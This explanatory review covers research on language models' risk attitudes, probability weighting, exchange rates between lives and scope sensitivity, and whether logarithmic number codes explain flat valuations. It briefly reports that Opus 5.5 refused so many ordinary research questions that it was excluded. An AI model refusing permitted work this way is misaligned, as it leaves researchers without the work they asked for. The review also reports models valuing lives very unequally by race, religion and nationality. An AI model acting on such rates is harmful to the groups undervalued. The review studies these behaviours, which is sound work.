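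Greater caution at high stakes is also reasonable up to a point. If a person values money by the logarithm of their total wealth, someone with $100,000 should be almost indifferent to the risk in the $10 gamble, an even chance of $5 or $15, and should give up about 13 per cent of the average to avoid the $10 million one. GPT-5.6 Sol follows a milder version of this pattern. The logarithmic rule does not explain why Sonnet 5 would give up a tenth of the average to avoid the $10 gamble.

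Newer models' choices tend to be closer to expected value. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at a sure 7.6 tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which is the risk-neutral result because the offers came in whole tokens. Earlier models also moved closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts in one prompt or reasoned before answering. Older models could usually calculate the expected value but more often chose against it because of details of the situation. Among the answers that agreed with expected value, the share that did not address the described situation rose from 35 per cent in GPT-4o to 93 per cent in GPT-5.6.

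This makes the models' choices more proportional but not necessarily better. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated most realistic cases as bare numbers, ignoring that a good can become less useful as one has more of it. Opus 5 was the exception. In a case where it managed a teachers' pension fund, it calculated that the riskier investment had the higher average return but chose the safer one, because a shortfall would harm retired people who could not recover from it. The later Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

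### Small and large probabilities

Under the consistency standard, the value of a chance should also rise in step with its probability. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Economists describe this with a weighting function, one version of which is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where w(p) is the weight that a person gives to a probability p. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, small probabilities count for too much (unless γ is very low), and above 1 they count for too little.

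Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated γ for seven models from their choices between lotteries. The formula fitted five of them acceptably by the researchers' own criteria. The last column of the table applies the formula to a 10 per cent chance.

| | γ | Weight given to a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.685 | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | 19% |
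| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | 13% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.888 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | 0.03% |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that GPT-5-Mini would almost ignore a one-in-ten chance. But the same fit put its loss aversion at a suspiciously round 4.000, and the formula matched even the better-fitting models only loosely. The prompts for GPT-5-Mini and Gemini also told them not to calculate expected values, so they made these judgements without the method they would probably use. When Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with words such as "unlikely", the estimates changed again.

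In a different gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all distorted probabilities more than people did. The models treated likely events as more likely than they were and unlikely events as less likely, whereas people usually do the opposite.

Models that reason before they answer look more consistent. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of lotteries. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely matched those of an agent that always maximises expected payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Open models fell into the same two groups, and the difference seemed to come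 from training in mathematical reasoning.

The values of γ in that study are less informative than the choices, because with only three pairs of lotteries, many values of γ predict the same choices. GPT-5.1's γ of 0.81 is close to the human 0.79, but this is weak evidence that it distorts probabilities as people do. The formula fitted both GPT-5.1 and the reasoning model Olmo-3-32B-Think almost perfectly, although Olmo's γ was 1.16. Using a different version of the formula changed the human estimate from 0.79 to 0.13.

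Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to work out the odds. The three leading reasoning models still mostly followed expected payoff, while the four conversational ones moved much further away from it. So a model can handle a probability well when it reads "70%" and badly when it has to infer the same figure from past payoffs. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that how much risk models take also depends on the scenario and on whether the outcomes are presented as gains or losses.

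Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured probability weights more directly, by finding the sure amount that a model treats as equal to a given chance of a prize. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B gave probabilities almost exactly their proper weight and valued gains almost in proportion to their size. It still preferred a known 50 per cent chance to an unknown one. When a prompt told it to feel afraid, it gave little weight even to high probabilities of winning.

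Mikaelson and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies (Opus 5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) only on even chances, and they say that very small probabilities of extreme outcomes still need study. A model that handles a 50 per cent chance correctly could still treat a one-in-a-million risk much like a one-in-a-thousand risk, or treat both as zero.

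## How models respond to the number of lives at stake

Saving 1,000 lives has no market price, so researchers have mostly studied how models choose between one number of lives and another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to such choices and found that the value models placed on saving lives appeared to rise with the logarithm of the number saved. But because of how they obtained the curves, it is unclear whether the curves measure value at all.

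### From forced choices to a curve

Each prompt described two outcomes, such as saving 600 people of one religion from a terminal illness and saving 500 people of another. The model had to choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour one letter.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the question comes up. The utility of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

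P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce all the choices together.

Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 500 outcomes of many kinds in 23 models and found that larger models made more consistent choices. The largest models produced cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 per cent of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

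For lives and amounts of wellbeing, the researchers fitted a second curve to the mean utilities of each group X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, and the slope a determines how much the number matters. Each tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds 2.3 × a to the utility. The curve followed GPT-4o's utilities closely for most groups. Mazeika and colleagues published rates only for groups where the mean squared error was 0.05 or less, which means a typical error of at most about 0.22 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. A good fit doesn't rule out similar shapes, such as a power curve with a small exponent.

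### Why the curve may not measure value

The shape of a utility curve comes from how inconsistently the model chooses between options. If it chooses 1,000 lives over 900 only slightly more often than not, the fit gives the two similar utilities. A ranking alone does not determine the shape, since any rising curve gives the same ranking.

Behaviour that follows Weber's law fits either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and the same problem arises with choices about how many lives to save. Suppose one adviser values every life equally but misjudges each number by about 20 per cent, while a second values lives by the logarithm of their number, with an error of 0.2 on that scale whatever the number. Both would choose to save 120 people rather than 100 about 74 per cent of the time, and 1,200 rather than 1,000 just as often. When one number is twice the other, both would choose the larger about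 99 per cent of the time. A logarithmic curve fits both advisers' choices equally well, although only the second adviser undervalues large numbers of lives.

We should therefore expect a logarithmic fit from any model whose comparisons of numbers roughly follow Weber's law. Gambles could separate the two explanations. Offered a choice between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, the first adviser would much prefer the gamble, while the second would be indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that in larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. The examples they give involve money and an election rather than lives, but if the result also holds for numbers of lives, the logarithmic curve describes how the models value them.

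### Exchange rates and the number at which they hold

Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to work out how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life. The implied value of a life was also higher in Pakistan than in China, and much higher in China than in the United States.

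To derive such a rate, set the utilities of two groups X and Y equal:

a_X ln n_X + b_X = a_Y ln n_Y + b_Y

and solve for the number of people in Y:

n_Y = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y) × n_X^(a_X / a_Y)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on n_X is 1, so the model would trade lives in one group for lives in the other at the same exchange rate whatever the number of lives, even though both curves are logarithmic.

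If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number. Take a_X = 0.6, b_X = 0, a_Y = 0.5 and b_Y = 0.46, which are invented values:

| People saved in X | Equally good number in Y | Y lives per X life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 million | 6.3 |

When the rate is calculated for one person, the model seems to favour Y. At 100 people it seems impartial, and at a million it favours X by more than six to one. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair of groups, so their figures can't show such a change.

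A large exchange rate can also come from a weak response to numbers. If both groups have the same slope a, the rate is e^(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between the utilities of saving the same number of people in each group. A gap of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 if the slope is 1, but a rate of 12 if the slope is 0.2. GPT-4o's rate of ten to one means that changing the country affected its choices as much as changing the number of people tenfold. The number may have had little effect, so the rate does not necessarily reflect a strong preference between countries.

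The same algebra gives a price for saving lives if money also has a logarithmic curve. The price is then proportional to

n^(slope for lives / slope for money)

so the ratio of the slopes is the scope elasticity. The experiment on terminal illness did include sums of money for reference, but the models ranked nearly all of them below saving any lives, so the choices provide little information about such a price.

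### News or rescue?

The prompts asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" One critic argued that a model could read this as asking which piece of news is better, rather than whom to rescue. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria is less welcome than the same news from Nigeria, because it also means that someone caught malaria where the disease is rare. A preference for the Nigerian news would then not be evidence of how much the model values either life.

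The critic reran the released code on GPT-4o with a wording that stated what happened to both groups. Instead of "600 people are saved", for example, an option said that 600 people of one religion are saved and 500 of another die. The exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| Rate | Original wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
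| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

*Utility Engineering*'s lead author replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, and that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so news of it implies nothing unusual about a country. He added that including "who would otherwise die" in the prompts had barely changed the sizes of the utilities. But he accepted that models have no single utility function, and reported that the rates came much closer to one-to-one when models could reason before answering. If the original wording already made clear that only one group would be rescued, stating this in full should have changed little. Instead it shifted the rates a lot, which is good evidence that the wording matters, whether or not GPT-4o took the original question to be about news.

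In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raised a different objection, that a forced choice can create a preference. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale of agreement. When the scale had four points and no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it for every pair.

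Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter whichever order the options appear in, and averaging over the two orders turns this into an even split. Their utilities predicted new choices better with this averaging, so forced choices can still be used to detect indifference. The neutral answers may also not reflect GPT-4o's preferences, since it may have learned to say that all lives are equal without choosing accordingly. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting logarithmic curves, so their results do not translate into exchange rates.

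### What survives the objections

The critic's rewording kept the groups in the same order but shrank the differences between them. The neutral option removed the ranking, though only for one model and one type of question. Mazeika and colleagues found that translating the prompts, rephrasing the question or relabelling the options changed the utilities little, but larger changes of setting have more effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) placed the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. The broad order of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could easily erase a 1.7-fold difference between two groups, though a tenfold difference might remain.

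These results are evidence against precise exchange rates, but not directly against the logarithmic shape, which concerns different numbers of people in the same group. Khan and colleagues compared countries with one another, so their test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also choose "No preference" between saving 10 and saving 100 people in the same country. The rewording may have affected the shape, but the published rates can't show whether it did, because a rate of e^(gap / a) falls if the gap between the groups narrows or if the model responds more to the number of people, which raises the slope a.

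If a model interprets the question as news, that could flatten the curve, because news that a million people survived a terminal illness implies that at least a million people had one. To test this, researchers would need to vary the number within one group under both wordings and compare the slopes.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure and measures the rank correlation between the number of people or animals saved and the fitted utility within each religion, country or species. This is a useful check on the procedure, because the critic's reruns of the original code sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. But a rank correlation tests only the ordering, so it would be perfect even if the fitted utility barely rose with the number saved.

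### Newer models and a simulated citizens' assembly

In October 2025, an independent analyst published exchange rates for newer models, obtained with a similar method. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices valued saving a white person from terminal illness an eighth as much as saving a black person, and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices valued white people about a twentieth as much as other racial groups, which were valued almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same pattern. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast gave people roughly equal value across both race and sex.

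The largest rate was about 7,000 to one, between undocumented immigrants and US immigration officers in Claude Haiku 4.5. If the slope were 0.3, this rate would require a utility gap of 2.7, less than half of a scale from −3 to 3. Such a gap would not show that the model would let 7,000 officers die to save one immigrant. The analysis used the same kind of question as the original, so the objections about wording apply to it too. It shows that large differences between groups still appear in newer models with such questions, but not whether these models respond more strongly to the number of people than older ones.

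Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of citizens that deliberates on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which played six citizens for each question. The citizens' profiles came from US census data, with a political party assigned at random. The researchers then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 of these questions. If a share p of the citizens preferred the first option, the training minimised

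−p log P(first option) − (1 − p) log P(second option)

which is lowest when the model chooses the first option with probability p. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been.

On 2,550 new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias fell. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, it named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training. The experiment shows that training can change many choices at once. This training would make a model's choices about lives more proportional to the number at stake only if the assembly's choices were more proportional than the model's. The simulated citizens imitate real people, who often undervalue large numbers of lives.

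### Changing only the number of victims

The most direct test varies the number of victims and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) used this test on 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model read about a humanitarian crisis and decided how much of a $5 budget to donate, in whole dollars. The number of victims was 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3 million, with or without a short story about them. The paper reports psychophysical numbing and "perfect quantity neglect", meaning that donations did not follow the number of victims.

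The $5 limit makes this result hard to interpret. In another experiment in the same study, models gave an average of $3.79 to victims described by statistics, and the maximum donation was only 32 per cent higher. More importantly, a flat donation may not be a mistake. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether ten people are hungry or 3 million, so a donor who wants to do the most good has no reason to give in proportion to the number in need. A test for misjudgement would have to vary how many people the donation helps.

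That other experiment compared a named child with a large group described by statistics. The models gave the child $4.06 more on average, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. In people, an analysis of many studies found an effect of about 0.10 for a single named victim, and a large replication found none. Some models trained to follow instructions showed a far larger effect than the average, while models specialised in reasoning tended to give more to the group. Asking models to reason step by step increased the effect from 0.15 to 0.41, and only instructions to reason about lives saved per dollar reliably removed it. Written reasoning therefore does not always give numbers more influence, since the model can also use it to elaborate on the child's story.

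Sacrificial dilemmas, in which saving several people means killing someone else, state how many people would be saved, but most also vary other details. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), the trolley threatens five people, five lobsters, a rich man or the user's best friend, depending on the version. One version nearly isolates the effect of number by putting five people on one track and four on the other. Even there, an answer in favour of diverting the trolley would show only that the model ranks five above four, and a refusal wouldn't show that it can't count, because it may reject killing four people to save five.

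A greater willingness to sacrifice one person for many isn't good evidence of sensitivity to numbers either. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate sacrificial acts both alone and after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. After discussion, all six found it more acceptable to harm one person directly in order to save several. Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study traced this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models, however, shifted because they gave less weight to moral rules or showed less favour to people close to them, not because they gave more weight to the number of lives.

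The subject matter also affects how far models respond to consequences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that both people and models were more willing to accept minor rule-breaking, such as obtaining an unapproved medicine, when told of its good consequences. In cases of assisted death, descriptions of a patient's agony shifted people's judgements but left most models' answers unchanged, probably because of safety training. Safety training could also keep a model's answer the same as the number of victims rises, even if the model represents that number accurately.

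### Numbers of animals

Some evaluations test whether models consider how many animals suffer. Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, a benchmark created by the groups Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, uses language models to grade answers on 13 aspects of reasoning about animal welfare. It counts an answer as scope-sensitive if the answer treats serious suffering as more urgent than slight suffering, and gives larger groups of animals priority over smaller ones. This definition requires answers to rank harms, but not to weigh them proportionally, and it combines severity with the number of animals.

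The published scores come from an earlier version of the benchmark:

| Model | Scope sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.414 | 0.644 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.443 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.614 | 0.782 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 0.641 | 0.680 |

Higher scores appear to be better, although the scoring instructions assign 0 to an answer that meets a criterion. If higher is better, all four models did worse on scope sensitivity than overall. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model would choose to save fewer animals, because a grader may also mark an answer down for never mentioning the number.

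The size of the differences is also hard to interpret. A calibration test of the earlier version used five variants of the open model Qwen3-32B, ranging from one prompted to regard animals as machines without feelings to one prompted to reject any bias against animals. The overall scores put the variants in the right order but ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. The unmodified model scored 0.79, near the top, although it often treated the use of animals as normal. The test did not calibrate scope sensitivity separately, so Grok's score of 0.641 can't be read as a scope elasticity, or as the share of cases in which it would help the larger group of animals.

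## Do the number codes explain the disproportionate judgements?

The argument that number codes cause flat valuations needs four premises:

1. Models store the size of a number in compressed form, with large numbers close together.
2. When a model puts a value on something, it uses this stored size.
3. Nothing between the stored size and the answer undoes the compression.
4. No other cause accounts for the flat valuations as well.

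If all four premises held, a model would give similar prices for protecting 1,450 and 145,000 people because it represents the two numbers as similar. The compressed spacing is well documented, at least in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters given short, uniform prompts. The other premises have much less support. Moreover, a compressed code causes errors only if it is also noisy or the model misreads it.

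### A precedent in human choices

Economists have made a similar argument about people, who often turn down small gambles that are better than fair. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain this without assuming that people dislike risk. On their account, people represent each sum of money imprecisely on a logarithmic mental scale. They interpret it using the sums they expect to see, which pulls their estimates towards typical amounts. The prize in a gamble is larger than the sure amount offered instead, so people underestimate the prize relative to the sure amount, and the gamble looks worse than it is.

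A person offered a choice between a sure amount C and a chance p of winning X is then indifferent when

X / C = (1 / p)^(1/β)

where β is the elasticity of the person's estimate with respect to the true amount. If β is 1, an even chance has to pay exactly twice the sure amount. In an experiment from 1951, one participant was indifferent between keeping five cents and an even chance of about 10.7 cents. The values that Khaw and colleagues use to fit these choices imply a β of about 0.93.

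They also ran an experiment in which 20 students each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58 per cent chance of a larger one. The formula contains only the ratio X/C, so multiplying both amounts by the same factor should leave the choices unchanged. This was nearly true for sure amounts from $5.55 to $22.20, and less so at $31.40. Students whose choices were more erratic also tended to be more risk-averse, as expected if noise causes both. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people said what they would pay for a lottery ticket. The logarithm of the price rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize.

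In this theory, the bias comes from noise. If people's impressions were perfectly precise, β would be 1 and they would choose by the average payoff, even on a logarithmic scale. The bias is also mild. With β at 0.93, a hundredfold increase in a sum multiplies the estimate by 73. Claude Sonnet 5's votes on water quality have an elasticity of 0.07, so a hundredfold increase multiplies the value by only 1.4.

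Khaw and colleagues do not claim that people always judge amounts this way. Anyone who calculates the average payoff exactly avoids the noise, so they chose a 58 per cent chance and uneven sums such as $7.85 to discourage mental arithmetic. Language models also have an exact alternative, because they encode a number's digits as well as its rough size.

### Compression without loss

A logarithmic code places large numbers close together without losing information about them. If a model stores 1,000 as 3 and 100,000 as 5, raising 10 to those powers gives back the original numbers. For numbers up to 999, models keep almost all of the information. Kadlčík and colleagues used probes to read these numbers from embeddings. The probes scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so their accuracy on the original embeddings did not come from the probes' flexibility.

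A model may not even need to invert the logarithm to give a proportional price. At $100 a person,

log(price) = log(100) + log(number of people)

On a logarithmic scale, the right prices for 1,450 and 145,000 people are exactly as far apart as the two numbers are. A model that computed its price on this scale would only have to add a constant to the logarithm of the number of people.

There is some evidence that models compute the size of a numerical answer before writing it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue. This model writes one digit at a time, so a reader can't see how long its answer is until it finishes. Probes of the model's activity before the first digit identified the answer's order of magnitude more than 90 per cent of the time. They also estimated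 how much the answers varied when the model continued the same series many times.

The next number in a series usually has the same order of magnitude as the numbers before it, so the probes could have done well partly by picking up information about the input. A test on series between −1 and 1 gives better evidence. The probe's squared error in predicting the model's average answer was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series. The probes were small neural networks, and the researchers did not test whether changing the model's activity changed its answer. The study therefore shows that the planned number is present in the activity, but not how the model uses it.

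The compressed number code is more likely to explain flat ratings than flat prices. If a model rated a benefit from 0 to 50 by taking a weighted sum of activity that follows the logarithm of the number of people, the rating would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in people.

Claude Sonnet 5's choices between gambles and sure sums are nearly proportional, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, because any compression would apply to both amounts and largely cancel out.

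### How much noise a flat valuation would need

Khaw and colleagues' theory makes it possible to work out how noisy a number code would have to be to explain a given elasticity. The calculation is an illustration and not a measured property of any model. It assumes that:

- The logarithms of the numbers a model expects to meet follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
- The activity carries the logarithm of n plus a random error, also bell-shaped, with standard deviation σ whatever the size of n.
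- The model combines its expectations with the noisy reading in the best possible way.
- It sets the value in proportion to the resulting estimate.

If the noisy reading is r, the best estimate of log n is

estimate = μ + b(r − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

b is close to 1 when the reading is precise, so the estimate stays close to the reading, and falls towards 0 as the reading gets noisier, until the estimate stays near the average whatever number is in the prompt. Multiplying n by k raises the estimate of log n by b × log k on average. This multiplies the estimated number by k^b, so the scope elasticity is b.

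For an elasticity of 0.07, the noise would have to be

σ / τ = √(1/0.07 − 1) ≈ 3.6

times the spread of the numbers themselves. The table shows what this would mean if the spread were a factor of ten, so that about two-thirds of the numbers a model expected lay within a factor of ten of the typical one.

| Noise divided by spread | Elasticity | Size of a typical error | Effect of a hundredfold increase on value |
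|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (the 1951 participant) | 0.93 | factor of 1.9 | 73 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | factor of 10 | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.2 | factor of 100 | 2.5 times |
| 3.64 | 0.07 | factor of 4,400 | 1.4 times |

An elasticity of 0.07 would thus require a code so poor that the model could easily mistake 1,000 people for 4.4 million. Probe errors are much smaller than this. Under the assumptions above, the elasticity equals R², the share of the variation in log n that a linear probe explains. For Mistral-7B, Yuchi and colleagues found an R² above 0.998 in fixed-format prompts and 0.51 in scientific papers. Even an elasticity of 0.51 would turn a hundredfold increase in people into a roughly tenfold increase in value. The probes that Bassi and Tomar trained on web text explained 54 to 69 per cent of the variation in order of magnitude, which suggests similar elasticities. These figures could understate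 what the models encode, since a single linear probe can miss information encoded along other directions.

If a model compared two readings with this much noise, it would pick the larger of 1,000 and 100,000 only about 65 per cent of the time. But Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers written in the same notation with perfect accuracy. A model might compare numbers by their digits and still value benefits by a much rougher sense of size, as Khaw and colleagues suggest people do. In that case, most of the noise would have to arise after the model had read the number correctly.

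Several of the assumptions are doubtful for language models. "Noise" here can only come from differences in wording and context, because repeating a prompt repeats the activity exactly. The variability that Cacioli measured between sentences fell slightly as numbers grew, so on this account the largest numbers should be pulled towards the average least. Mistral's errors in scientific papers probably did not follow a bell curve, since its typical error there was only 19 per cent and a few very large misses must have lowered the R². A model also may not combine its expectations with the reading in the best possible way. If it relied far too much on its expectations, its valuations could be very flat even with an accurate code, but the fault would then lie in how it used the code.

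### Whether valuations depend on the number code

Hardly any direct evidence shows that models use their stored sizes when they value things. Cacioli's steering experiments tested comparisons between quantities rather than value judgements. Even for those comparisons, changing the model's internal activity had little specific effect at the layer where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic.

The closest study, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026), looks at how a model weighs pain and pleasure. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. It always chose 3 when nothing else was at stake. When the prompt said that choosing 3 would also cause pain, rated from 1 to 10, the model never chose 3 in 500 trials. Its choices were the same for the mildest pain as for the worst imaginable.

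This completely flat response isn't clearly a mistake, because avoiding even slight pain may be worth a single point. The researchers would have had to vary the number of points to find out whether the model gave more weight to severe pain. The results for pleasure are more puzzling. When choosing 2 brought pleasure, the model gave up a point for it in 97 per cent of trials if the pleasure was rated by a number, but in only one of 400 trials if it was described in words such as "very mild" or "extremely intense". The model was therefore far more willing to give up a point for a pleasure rated 1 out of 10 than for one described as extremely intense.

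Inside the model, linear probes explained up to 81 per cent of the variation in the stated intensity of pain. But Bianco and Shiller tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, so the figure could be inflated. They then steered the model's activity along the direction that separates pain prompts from pleasure prompts. Before steering, the score for "2" was 1.25 higher than the score for "3". At the most sensitive place they tested, steering raised or lowered this gap by about 2, but only when the steering was very strong. Removing the direction at another place lowered the gap by just 0.125. These experiments don't show whether the model uses the intensity it encodes, because the direction distinguishes pain from pleasure rather than mild pain from severe pain. They also covered only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers.

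Evidence from games suggests that a model can encode a useful quantity but make little use of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game with hidden information. In one, the model had to work out from past rounds how often its opponent chose each of two moves. In another, a form of poker, it had to infer the other players' cards. Linear probes usually recovered these hidden facts from the models' internal activity more accurately than the models stated them when asked.

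The models rarely acted on this information as well as they could have. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best move given the decoded estimates would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. Steering the activity towards a different estimate had only a weak effect on the chosen move. A bias towards particular letters, such as always preferring the move labelled A, explained part of the poor play. Estimates stated in the prompt influenced the moves more than the models' internal estimates did, but did not consistently raise the payoffs. The hidden quantities were mostly probabilities and cards rather than numbers of people or dollars, so the study shows only that a model can encode a quantity without using it well.

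Yuchi and colleagues found the same kind of gap for the size of numbers. When one of the two numbers was in scientific notation, Mistral-7B compared them correctly exactly half the time, while a linear classifier reading its activity was right 96 per cent of the time. Mistral and Llama-2-7B ignored the values and nearly always named the second number. The models' activity contained information about how large the numbers were that their answers did not reflect.

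### When the same model judges amounts side by side

GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 gave nearly flat ratings to amounts of money in separate prompts and nearly proportional ratings to the same amounts in one list. The models' weights were the same in both tests, so they must encode the amounts well enough to rate them proportionally. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that the code no longer distinguishes small amounts from large ones.

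To explain the rise in the exponent from about 0.18 to 0.93, the noise account needs an awkward extra assumption, that the noise fell to about an eighth of its previous level relative to the spread of expected amounts. A list of amounts between £0.20 and £12 probably narrows the range that a model expects, which would flatten the estimates, so the noise itself would probably have to fall even further. This is conceivable, since attention lets each amount in a list draw on the ones before it, but nobody has measured such a fall.

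The spacing of the code could still matter when a model has nothing to compare an amount with. The model might then convert the amount's position on a compressed scale directly into a rating, but work out proportions when other amounts are in view. Marks and Vollberg propose something similar, though without referring to number codes. In their view, a model asked about one amount reproduces a general link between money and feelings that it learned from text, but calculates when other amounts are in view. They conclude that models construct a valuation when asked for one instead of retrieving it from a fixed internal scale.

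Differences between models and between runs are hard to attribute to the number code. The exponents for single amounts varied widely between models, and the lowest, 0.01, gives a much flatter curve than one would expect if ratings followed a logarithmic scale. When models could see their earlier ratings, the curve for one model rating the same amounts ranged from a straight line to nearly a step across separate runs. These differences must have come from the order of the questions and the ratings the model had already given.

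### Other explanations

Models learn from text in which people put values on things, and people's valuations are often flat too. A model that imitated people would give flat valuations even if its number code were perfect. In the water survey, the human elasticities were close to zero, like Sonnet 5's. In the prompt for their gambling questions, Marks and Vollberg also told each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", which may have encouraged it to answer as a person would.

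The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave flat ratings, so the pattern can arise from training on text alone. But the logarithmic spacing of numbers also arises from text, so this result fits both imitation of people and the number codes. The models don't copy people exactly, since Sonnet 5 gave much higher water prices than people did and most models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Imitation could still explain why the valuations rise so slowly, even if it doesn't explain their level.

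Research on how people react to disasters suggests one way this flatness could arise. In the British Academy article, Christopher Olivola explains a theory he developed with Namika Sagara, that people judge a death toll by its rank among the tolls they have come across. Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters: 90 killed fewer than 10 people, nine killed between 10 and 999, and one killed more than 1,000. A toll of 10 exceeds 90 per cent of these and a toll of 1,000 exceeds 99 per cent, so the second would seem only a tenth worse. When Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in four countries, sensitivity fell off faster with rising death tolls in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where large disasters are more common.

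This theory places the compression in how people value quantities, whereas the efficient-coding explanation places it in how they represent numbers. A person could know exactly how large 1,000 is and still find 1,000 deaths only slightly worse than 10. The theory also predicts that valuations flatten differently depending on what is being valued, since people come across different ranges of death tolls, salaries and distances. A general number code should flatten all of these in much the same way. If language models learned from news reports how death tolls rank against one another, their valuations of lives could be flat for reasons unrelated to how they represent numerals.

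The limits of a rating scale are a simpler explanation, but they apply only to ratings. If a model gave a £12 win the full 50 points, it couldn't rate a £1,000 win any higher. If it kept the scale proportional up to £1,000, the £12 win would get less than one point. A compressed scale is a sensible compromise until the model sees the full range. Rating limits can't explain flat valuations in the water survey, where the models voted on a tax. However, the survey's top rate of $3,000 also limited how high a measured price could go.

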